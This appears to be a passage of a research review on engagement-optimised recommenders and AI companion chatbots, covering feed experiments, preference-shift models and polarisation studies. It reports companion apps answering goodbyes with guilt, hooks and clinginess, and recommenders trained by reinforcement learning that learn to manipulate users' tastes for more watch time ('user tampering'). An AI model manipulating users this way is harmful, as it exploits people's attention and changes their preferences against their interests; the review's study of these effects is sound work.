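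People can also overuse an app and still get a lot out of it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year, beyond anything they pay for it. People who cut down reported better concentration and less distraction, but no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. On these figures, the typical user would be better off using social media less, but not giving it up entirely.

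### When everyone else is on the app

Researchers usually estimate a platform's value by asking how much a person would have to be paid to quit while everyone else stays. But if everyone she knows is on TikTok, leaving alone may be worse than living in a world where nobody has it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments to give them a reason to answer honestly.

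They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to switch off her account for four weeks while other people carried on as usual. The average was $55 for TikTok users and $47 for Instagram users. When students imagined that the other participants at their university were switching off too, the average for TikTok users fell to $39. Finally, students said whether they would want all the participants, themselves included, to be switched off. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this and Instagram users $6.

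60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would pay something for the joint switch-off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that the average for TikTok rises to $43 if they also count students who don't use it. Users who wished a platform did not exist most often said they still used it for fear of missing out, and some mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

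These students may have perfect self-control. Each is better off using TikTok while the others do, even if most would prefer that nobody used it. A time limit on one student's phone would not solve this problem and might make it worse. The finding therefore supports a different reading of "longer than they would choose", in which people would choose differently if they could decide together.

The students put a price on a month without the app across their campus, which may sound more appealing than losing it for good. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the switch-off study, and people who dislike social media may have been more willing to join. But the answers don't reflect a general dislike of phone apps, because students in a parallel experiment on map apps valued having them around.

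This trap probably matters less for AI content. A student who leaves TikTok misses what her friends are watching and talking about, but her friends won't have seen a video that a system made only for her, or her private conversation with a chatbot. The trap could still bring viewers to AI clips when a company puts them in the same feed as friends' posts, because people who stay for their friends will see the clips too.

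### What people say they want to see

Researchers can also find out whether a feed serves its users by asking them about each post. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

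Overall, users liked the tweets the ranking chose slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). For political tweets, they liked the ranking's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those choices were also much angrier. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so people were spending extra time on a feed whose political tweets, at least, they liked less than the recent ones.

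*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that a system trained on behaviour learns mostly about quick reactions such as anger and envy, because these are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. This fits the result for political tweets, but it fits the overall result less well. If engagement were mostly a poor guide to what people prefer, they should have liked the other tweets the ranking chose less too.

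Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what people said they wanted. The resulting feed was happier and less angry. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Tweets hostile to the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want therefore makes feeds less angry but may reinforce echo chambers, though the study had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

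These tweets came from a feed of mostly human-made posts, and judging twenty of them in a survey is not much like scrolling. But a similar gap appears in AI-made adverts, where ByteDance's model of people's quality judgements was barely better than chance at predicting clicks.

### Companion chatbots and goodbyes

Unlike video app users, chatbot users sometimes say goodbye before they leave, which gives the company a chance to keep them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. The share was above half in some of the longest conversations.

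The researchers then tested how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before saying something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used guilt, a hook or some other pressure to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had none.

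The audit can't show whether the other chatbots do this because companies trained them to. Chai has the lowest rate of the five, even though Chai Research published a method for choosing replies by engagement. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer large numbers of characters, many written by users, who may have made some of them possessive. A language model can also learn clingy goodbyes from fiction. Even then, a company that rewards longer conversations would have little reason to remove them.

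De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then send it a goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
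| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but measured in time, the effect is at most about 80 seconds. Part of it is ordinary manners, because when someone says they have one more thing to tell you, you ask what it is. Participants were also leaving because the instructions told them to, not because they had somewhere to be.

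The statistical analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, which is more worrying than how long they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people replied after a pressuring message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at one more thing worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, so it didn't depend on a long acquaintance.

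Users' annoyance may limit some of these tactics. Another 1,137 people read a short goodbye exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea, 74 after the arm-grabbing and 43 after the hint of one more thing. The hint, which had kept people longest, was no more likely than the neutral reply to make readers say they would quit, and a company testing replies by how long people stay would tend to keep it.

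These experiments lasted minutes, but the fear about companions is that attachment grows over months. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on longer use and reports that companions can reduce chronic loneliness, especially in people who already have some social contact, but that prolonged reliance on them for comfort risks dependence, distress at separation and withdrawal from other people. Denton and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction cannot distinguish these outcomes, because comfort affects ratings immediately and dependence does not.

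Hours of use cannot show whether people stay longer than they would choose. A lonely man who talks to an AI companion for two hours every evening may be doing what he wants. A more informative trial would give heavy users an optional lock like the one Allcott and colleagues offered, and measure how many chose to keep it.

### Do AI posts and videos hold people better?

A direct test would randomly assign people to feeds of AI-made or human-made posts and compare how long they stay. The nearest experiment among the recent studies is about written discussion. In *The impact of generative AI on social media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) put 680 Americans into a realistic social media setting and studied both what people wrote with AI tools and how others received it. They found that some tools increased engagement and the amount people wrote, but made the discussion seem lower in quality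 and less authentic. This resembles the pattern in Kleinberg's model, where activity rises as value falls, although people can think little of a discussion and still enjoy it.

*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) is a larger study with weaker evidence about cause. It compared posts by the same person and found that posts with more signs of AI writing drew more reactions and comments. This comparison rules out the explanation that popular people use AI more. But the AI-assisted posts were also longer, contained fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow, and posts that ask for comments tend to get them whether or not AI was used.

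*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about low-quality AI content, or "slop", suggests that rapid scene changes and bright colours can make slop videos hard to look away from, and that they may meet the same wish for escape as other short videos. But people may lose interest in something once they know that AI made it. *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, from the newsletter Science Says, summarises eight experiments and an analysis of a million TikTok posts in which people engaged less with posts they knew to be AI-made. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI*, however, describes a study of short videos in which disclosing the use of AI could raise engagement even while it lowered people's opinion of the quality.

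These studies mostly measure reactions, comments and opinions, not how long people stay. *Social Media Viewership Experiment* (Noy and Rao, 2026), a trial registered for September 2026, has a more suitable design. Participants scroll through randomised feeds of TikTok videos for 20 minutes while the researchers record how they engage with different types of video. The same method could compare AI-made videos with human-made ones, but a fixed 20 minutes would not show which feed people would keep watching.

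Even if such a trial found that people tire of the average AI video, as Sora's users may have done, they might not tire of the ones a recommender picks for them. A recommender can drop most AI clips and keep showing the few that people watch to the end.

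## Why could optimising for engagement change what people want?

A recommender that keeps only the clips a viewer watches to the end adapts to her tastes, but watching can also change them. If some tastes lead to longer viewing than others, a system rewarded for viewing time can increase its reward by shifting her towards those tastes, even if nobody at the company intends it.

### A worked example

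Suppose an app shows a viewer either calm videos or outrage videos in each session. Calm videos always hold her for 10 minutes. Outrage videos hold her for only 8 minutes at first, but each viewing adds a minute, up to a maximum of 14. These invented numbers give the following totals:

| Session | Calm: total minutes so far | Outrage: minutes this session | Outrage: total minutes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
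| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 27 |
| 4 | 40 | 11 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | 12 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 13 | 63 |
| 7 | 70 | 14 | 77 |
| 8 | 80 | 14 | 91 |
| 9 | 90 | 14 | 105 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 119 |

Which content the system picks depends on how far ahead it plans. If it plans for one session, it picks calm, which scores 10 against 8 for outrage, but if it plans for ten, it picks outrage, which totals 119 against 100 for calm. The totals are equal after five sessions, and outrage leads from the sixth.

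Reinforcement learning tries different sequences of videos on many viewers and favours those that produce more total watch time. A minute counts the same whether the system found a video the viewer already liked or changed what the viewer likes. The system can therefore find a sequence that draws viewers towards outrage without any theory of psychology.

The outrage videos are excellent by the tastes the viewer ends up with, but by her original tastes each outrage session is still worth only 8, so the whole path is worth 80, compared with 100 for calm.

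A short-sighted system can cause the same shift as a side effect. Suppose it happens to show a new viewer three outrage videos while it is still trying things out. The next one would hold her for 11 minutes, so this system now chooses outrage too, and keeps choosing it as her viewing time climbs to 14 minutes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a related effect from a field experiment. A platform's recommender learned from how people behaved during a temporary campaign for a good cause, and their engagement stayed different afterwards. The campaign changed the feed, but it may not have changed people's tastes.

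### Incentives that a change of training can expose

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive. If a company grades a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can score higher by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving some of them away. An audience can therefore become angrier because calmer people leave, even if nobody who stays has changed.

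Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the system does not act on it. Training that rewards only immediate results usually hides the incentive to change users, because the benefit of changing them comes later. They tested whether changing the training method could lead a system to act on this incentive.

Their simplest reinforcement learning test is a game in which a system repeatedly chooses between two moves. The selfish move adds half a point to the current round's score but takes a full point off the next. Training rewarded only the current round, so the system should always have chosen the selfish move, and under the ordinary method it nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often learned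 to give up the half point, because copies that happened to do so ended up with higher scores and were duplicated.

A company can do this kind of selection by hand. If its engineers build several short-sighted recommenders, test each for two months and keep the one with the best retention, they are selecting for long-term effects they never trained any of the recommenders to produce.

The researchers also simulated a news site with several types of user. These users became more interested in any topic they saw in the top slot, and they visited more often if they liked what they saw there. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but moved users' interests faster and further. It also changed the mix of users faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually dominated the audience.

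Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into their simulation, so their result shows how much a training method can amplify that influence, but not whether it exists in real life. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. This suggests the problem could get worse as recommenders improve.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each copy to a different group of users so that it cannot benefit from having changed the previous group. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

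### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating users' opinions through its suggestions to get more engagement later. The paper's formal test compares the recommender with the same system trained in an imagined world where suggestions have no effect on what people like. If the two would ever make different suggestions, the real recommender is exploiting user tampering.

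The ten-session system in the worked example fails this test because it would show calm videos if outrage videos always held the viewer for 8 minutes. But a music app that plays easy pieces first, so that listeners come to enjoy harder ones, could also fail. The test detects that a system is using its influence on people's tastes, but doesn't determine whether that influence is wrong.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that suggests 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender trained on five users with different starting tastes. For example, the moderate left-winger had a 30% chance of clicking a left-wing article, 25% for a centrist one and 10% for a right-wing one. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more likely to click on articles from their own side, and capped every click probability at 75%.

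With left-wing users, the trained recommender typically went through three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles and recorded the response.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were by then more likely to click.

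It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not change the centrist's tastes, because the simulation gave it no way to do so. The same stages appeared with four users who had not been part of the training.

For comparison, the researchers tried a crude recommender that suggested articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had drawn the most clicks. It earned about as much reward as the manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But it also means a company could stop tampering and lose almost no reward, if it knew the tampering was happening.

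The middle stage depends entirely on the backlash. If people instead became fonder of whatever they saw, a recommender could not push left-wing users further left by showing them right-wing articles. It might still change their tastes in another way.

### Penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it, and then train it to cause less change. Their training score adds two terms to ordinary engagement:

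$$\text{score} = E_{\text{now}} + \nu_1 E_{\text{first}} + \nu_2 E_{\text{natural}}$$

$E_{\text{now}}$ is engagement under the user's tastes as they develop. $E_{\text{first}}$ is how engaging the same items would have been under her starting tastes, and $E_{\text{natural}}$ is how engaging they would have been under the tastes she would have developed with a random feed. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two count.

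A penalty strong enough for one planning horizon may be too weak for a longer one. In the worked example, suppose the company counts first tastes as much as current engagement and ignores the third term. Over ten sessions, calm scores 100 + 100 = 200 and outrage scores 119 + 80 = 199, so the system picks calm. But each further session adds 20 to the calm total and 22 to the outrage total, so a system that plans for eleven sessions picks outrage again. If the company gives first tastes double weight, calm stays ahead however far the system plans.

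Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle. Users with tastes in two regions of the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers compared recommenders that planned one step ahead with others that planned further. In the penalised versions, they gave all three terms equal weight. The table shows average totals.

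| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone to one region of the circle, where they enjoyed things they would not have valued before. The short-horizon recommender moved people in the same direction, but not as far.

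The penalty kept users much closer to both comparison points. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30%, though the paper describes engagement as only slightly lower. That loss is much larger than the gain from Meta's best Reels release, so few companies would accept it unless they had to. But a company moving from the ordinary short-sighted system to the penalised long-horizon one would lose only about 8% of its engagement.

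Companies can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. A penalised recommender trained against this model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves. The model overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's combined score on the three measures, putting it at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. But it still ranked that recommender below the penalised version, so the error wouldn't change the choice between them.

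Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting is like that. Their "natural" comparison, a random feed, is also debatable, because someone who spent a month with one might develop tastes that she would never have developed offline.

### Whose preferences should count?

Protecting a viewer's original tastes seems reasonable when the alternative is outrage, but less so if she is 14 or has just become interested in politics. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) look for a better rule in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function scores each outcome, and most AI training assumes that a person's reward function never changes. In their model it changes over time, partly because of what the AI does. They compare eight rules for judging the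 AI's behaviour and find a flaw in each.

| Judge the system by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to give her preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Her preferences at the end | Any change passes if she approves of it afterwards |
| Her preferences at the start | She may be stuck with preferences she would have outgrown |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her to develop better ones |
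| Her preferences at each moment, if the system leaves them as they would have been without it | There may be almost nothing useful the system can do |
| Her reaction to the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system becomes less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, none of which may be worse off than with no system | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

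Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement roughly follow the first rule, because each click comes from the person as she is at that moment. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video scores −100, and every later one scores +100. Under the first rule, a system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him.

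The starting-preferences rule would protect Bob only if he began using the system before he came to believe in conspiracies. If he already believed in them, a system that followed the rule would keep him that way. Following the rule can even change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that helped him achieve his original ambition would change him into someone who wished it had not helped.

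Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for simple cases with two sets of preferences, where a system can move a person from the first to the second but not back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, the change is always worthwhile under the first rule, provided the system plans far enough ahead. In the worked example, 14 minutes a session with the change is more than 10 without it, so the system eventually recovers the three minutes it lost in the first two sessions.

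Planning further ahead can also reduce harm, though. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the feed less, and only a system that counts later visits will detect the loss. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. So a company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of one bad form of influence can make another profitable.

An acceptable system may still be possible. Carroll and colleagues point out that people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a general theory of how to do it. But a company that trains on engagement has adopted one of these rules, whether or not anyone there thought about it.

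### What a generator adds

A recommender can only lead a viewer through videos that exist. If it has calm videos and furious ones but nothing in between, moving her to the furious ones means two shorter sessions before her viewing time rises. A generator could make the videos in between. Suppose it makes a calm video with a slightly angry ending, which immediately holds her for 10.5 minutes, longer than a fully calm one would. Even a system trained to maximise only the next session's viewing time would select it. If she gets used to that, a slightly angrier version may hold her for 11 minutes. Because no step shortens her viewing time, such short-sighted training no longer offers much protection against changing what she wants.

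Existing catalogues may already be large enough for this. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the largest platforms had hundreds of millions of items by the 2010s, which must include many videos with a mildly annoyed tone on most subjects. Gaps are more likely for unusual combinations of interests. *TailorMind* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalised content, points out that a recommender limited to a catalogue must settle for the nearest match. A company with a generator can have the missing item made, as Kuaishou's queue of missing adverts illustrates. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) says the distinction between choosing items and creating them is increasingly blurred.

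Generation also lets the content and the audience change each other. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) sets out a mathematical model of this loop:

1. The generator shows users two or more of its outputs.
2. The users pick the one they prefer.
3. The company trains the next version of the generator on those picks, either alone or mixed with real data.
4. The users' preferences shift in response to what they have seen, and the cycle starts again.

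In the worked example, the outrage videos stay the same and only the viewer changes. When a model is trained on the content people pick, the content changes too. A small shift towards anger in their picks makes the next batch angrier, and that batch may shift their preferences further. Mixing in real data should slow the drift, because that part of the training material does not depend on the latest picks.

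These effects can occur without malice from anyone in the company. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest make this point about generative models in recommenders more generally, and add that even well-meant attempts to prevent harm sometimes cause it. However, they mostly discuss stereotyping and poor service rather than changed preferences.

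### Do tastes move so predictably?

In the worked example, the viewer's taste for outrage rises by exactly a minute each time and never falls. Psychologists have found several effects that change preferences in different directions. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reviews three: mere exposure (people come to like what they see often), operant conditioning (people repeat behaviour that has been rewarded) and hedonic adaptation (people's reactions return to their usual level after a time).

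The worked example assumes something like mere exposure. The review cites research on adverts and audiovisual content in which each extra exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar a product was, the rise was only 0.03 points. These averages are for adverts and similar material, and a company can't tell from them how much one viewer will come to like one kind of video.

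Hedonic adaptation could reverse the result. Suppose the viewer's first four outrage sessions last 8, 9, 10 and 11 minutes, but then she tires of outrage and the next six last 10, 9, 8, 8, 8 and 8. The total is 89 minutes, less than the 100 from calm videos, so a system that planned ahead would leave her tastes alone. Real people probably both acquire tastes and tire of them, and a system trained on data from millions of people could learn which effect is stronger for each kind of video. It would then change tastes only where the change lasted long enough to increase total viewing time.

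Engagement optimisation may change some preferences more easily than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. It reviews evidence that people's choices change their preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. A viewer with no settled opinion about celebrity quarrels may therefore be easy to influence, but a few sessions probably won't change her religion or her loyalty to her family. Minutes watched mostly reflect short-term wants, so a system rewarded for minutes gains reward from changing her values only if the new values make her watch more.

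Kanwal and Tran also argue that people often form preferences while choosing, instead of relying on fixed ones. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. If preferences are this unsettled, there may be no single set of initial preferences for a penalty to protect.

### How far ahead do companies train?

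The incentive is strongest when a company rewards its system over many sessions, but recent technical papers mostly describe shorter periods. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a push-notification system that learns from the videos a user watches in the session after tapping a notification. *SaFRO* (2026), on search in Kuaishou's app, covers a slightly longer period: it uses a simulator to predict whether a user will return the next day. The stated reason for using a simulator is that past records cannot show how a new system would affect long-term retention.

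Live tests run for longer. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a seven-day test on the short-video app Kwai in Brazil, in which a new recommender raised time spent per device by 0.37% and the number of users who returned on day seven by 0.19%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that Pinterest trained to predict whether people would revisit saved pins on the same day or within a week. Pinterest tested it for two months on groups of about 12 million users.

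Even a horizon of a day or a week may be long enough for a system to gain from changing someone's tastes. In the worked example this takes six sessions, and a person who opens an app five times a day reaches the sixth by the second morning. Whether the system gains depends on how fast tastes change compared with the period the company rewards. A week may be long enough to develop a taste for a new kind of video but too short to change someone's politics. If so, companies' current training rewards small, quick shifts and does little to reward deep, slow ones directly. The deep ones could still happen as side effects, or because the company keeps whichever version does best over several months.

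### Users who push back

Most of these models treat viewers as passive, but people can notice that a feed is changing them and stop clicking. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user with an opinion between −1 and 1. Each time she clicks, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and the recommended content. When she doesn't click, the average leaves out the recommended content.

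In a simple case without her friends, their share of the weight goes to her current opinion. Her original opinion is 0, and the app always recommends content at 1. Her original opinion gets 40% of the weight, her current opinion 20% and the content 40%. If she clicks every time, her opinion settles at 0.5, halfway to the content. If she then stops clicking, her opinion moves two-thirds of the way back to 0 at each step and soon returns almost to where it began.

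The "reactive" user in the paper becomes less likely to click whenever her opinion has moved more than a set distance from where it started. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her original view, her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The company gets fewer clicks, and she gives up some entertainment to keep her opinion, which is worthwhile if she cares enough about keeping it.

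Her friends limit how well this works. If their opinion has settled at 0.5 because they still click on everything, and the 20% weight now goes to them, hers settles at about 0.17 even after she stops. She must also remember what she used to think and still want to think it. Once converted, Bob would see no reason to click less. The result also depends on the model's assumption that opinions return when exposure ends, which is the same hedonic adaptation that would make a shift less profitable.

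Users can also act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, in which 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. The researchers then used reading records from the book site Goodreads to simulate a campaign. In it, 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added a niche book to their shelves, along with other books by niche authors. A recommender trained on the altered records made much better suggestions to readers who preferred niche books, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

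This kind of protest changes what people see, which may slow a drift towards whatever is most popular. But it works by adding clicks, whereas the reactive user withholds them. Fedorova and colleagues show that a successful campaign can therefore leave an engagement-maximising platform better off than if its users had followed their own tastes.

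## Do people's preferences change in practice?

Mathematical models can show why a system might gain from changing its users' preferences, but simulated users change because they are programmed to. With real people, it is hard to tell a change of taste from a change in what the app offers. If an app shows a viewer more outrage videos in March than it did in January, she will probably watch more of them, even if she likes them no better. Her viewing record then looks just like that of someone whose taste has changed.

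The MusicLab experiment shows how much choices can depend on ranking. As Lerman describes it, participants chose among songs by unknown artists, which the site ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Different songs became hits in different groups, though the settings were otherwise identical, and a song's quality, as measured in a control group, poorly predicted its success. A few early downloads had put different songs at the top, but someone who saw only the download counts might think the groups had different tastes.

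A convincing study has to assign people to feeds or chatbots at random, because people who choose a feed of angry posts may already have been angry. It also has to measure what they think or want outside the app, for instance with a survey, and repeat the measurement some time after the exposure ends, because an effect that disappears within a week is not a preference shift.

Most of the experiments measured political opinions or feelings towards the other party's supporters. Researchers have studied tastes (what a person enjoys) and values (what she thinks is important in life) much less, although the concern is mostly about these.

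### Replacing the ranked feed in 2020

During the 2020 US election, Meta and a team of academics took a random group of Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part, and moved them from ranked feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These people spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Over the three-month study, the new feed made no significant difference to their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their feelings towards the other party.

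*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) reports a companion experiment that tested whether echo chambers make people more extreme. The researchers kept the ranked feed but pushed down all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Among 23,377 Facebook users, like-minded sources supplied 36% of the content seen by the treated group, compared with 54% for the control group. The treatment had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures.

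Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure, but not smaller ones. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged these results in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointing out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed ranking during the experiment to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes, so these changes may explain a large part of the gap.

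This is a strong objection to any claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It is a weaker objection to the finding about attitudes. For part of the study, the comparison was with an unusually cautious ranked feed, so we learn less about the normal one, but Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the normal feed would have changed anyone's attitudes.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the professor whose job was to evaluate Meta's collaboration with the researchers called the studies rigorous, but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

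### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching people to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. *Science* published the paper in 2025 under a different title.

Researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X, all Democrats or Republicans, in the summer before the 2024 election. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group. In another, it added about 11 hostile posts a day.

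After a week, participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. About three-quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

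People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt about 5 points less angry while scrolling, and those who saw more felt about 5 points angrier. This difference was gone by the final survey a day later. Piccardi and colleagues did not survey people again, so we don't know how long the change in warmth lasted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, they compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives designed to be better for society. One moved compassionate and curious posts up and insults down, and another added news from 95 outlets.

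On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. On a wider measure of polarisation, which also included how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The alternatives had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news.

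The polarisation result was one of ten main outcomes, and it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the new rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. But the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, which matched what Piccardi and colleagues had found. The extension worked only on computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the experiment probably understates the effect of changing someone's whole feed.

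These results do not suggest that a company would lose much engagement by showing fewer hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent. In Stray and colleagues' study, participants spent about 20 seconds more per day on X and about 20 seconds less on Facebook. However, Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts draw more engagement than other posts. A system trained on engagement may therefore show people more political posts of all kinds, including hostile ones.

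A team led by William Brady tested this more directly by building its own engagement-based feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed.

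Users of the feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. These changes in belief might eventually affect how users behave, but they did not post, like or share differently within eight weeks.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

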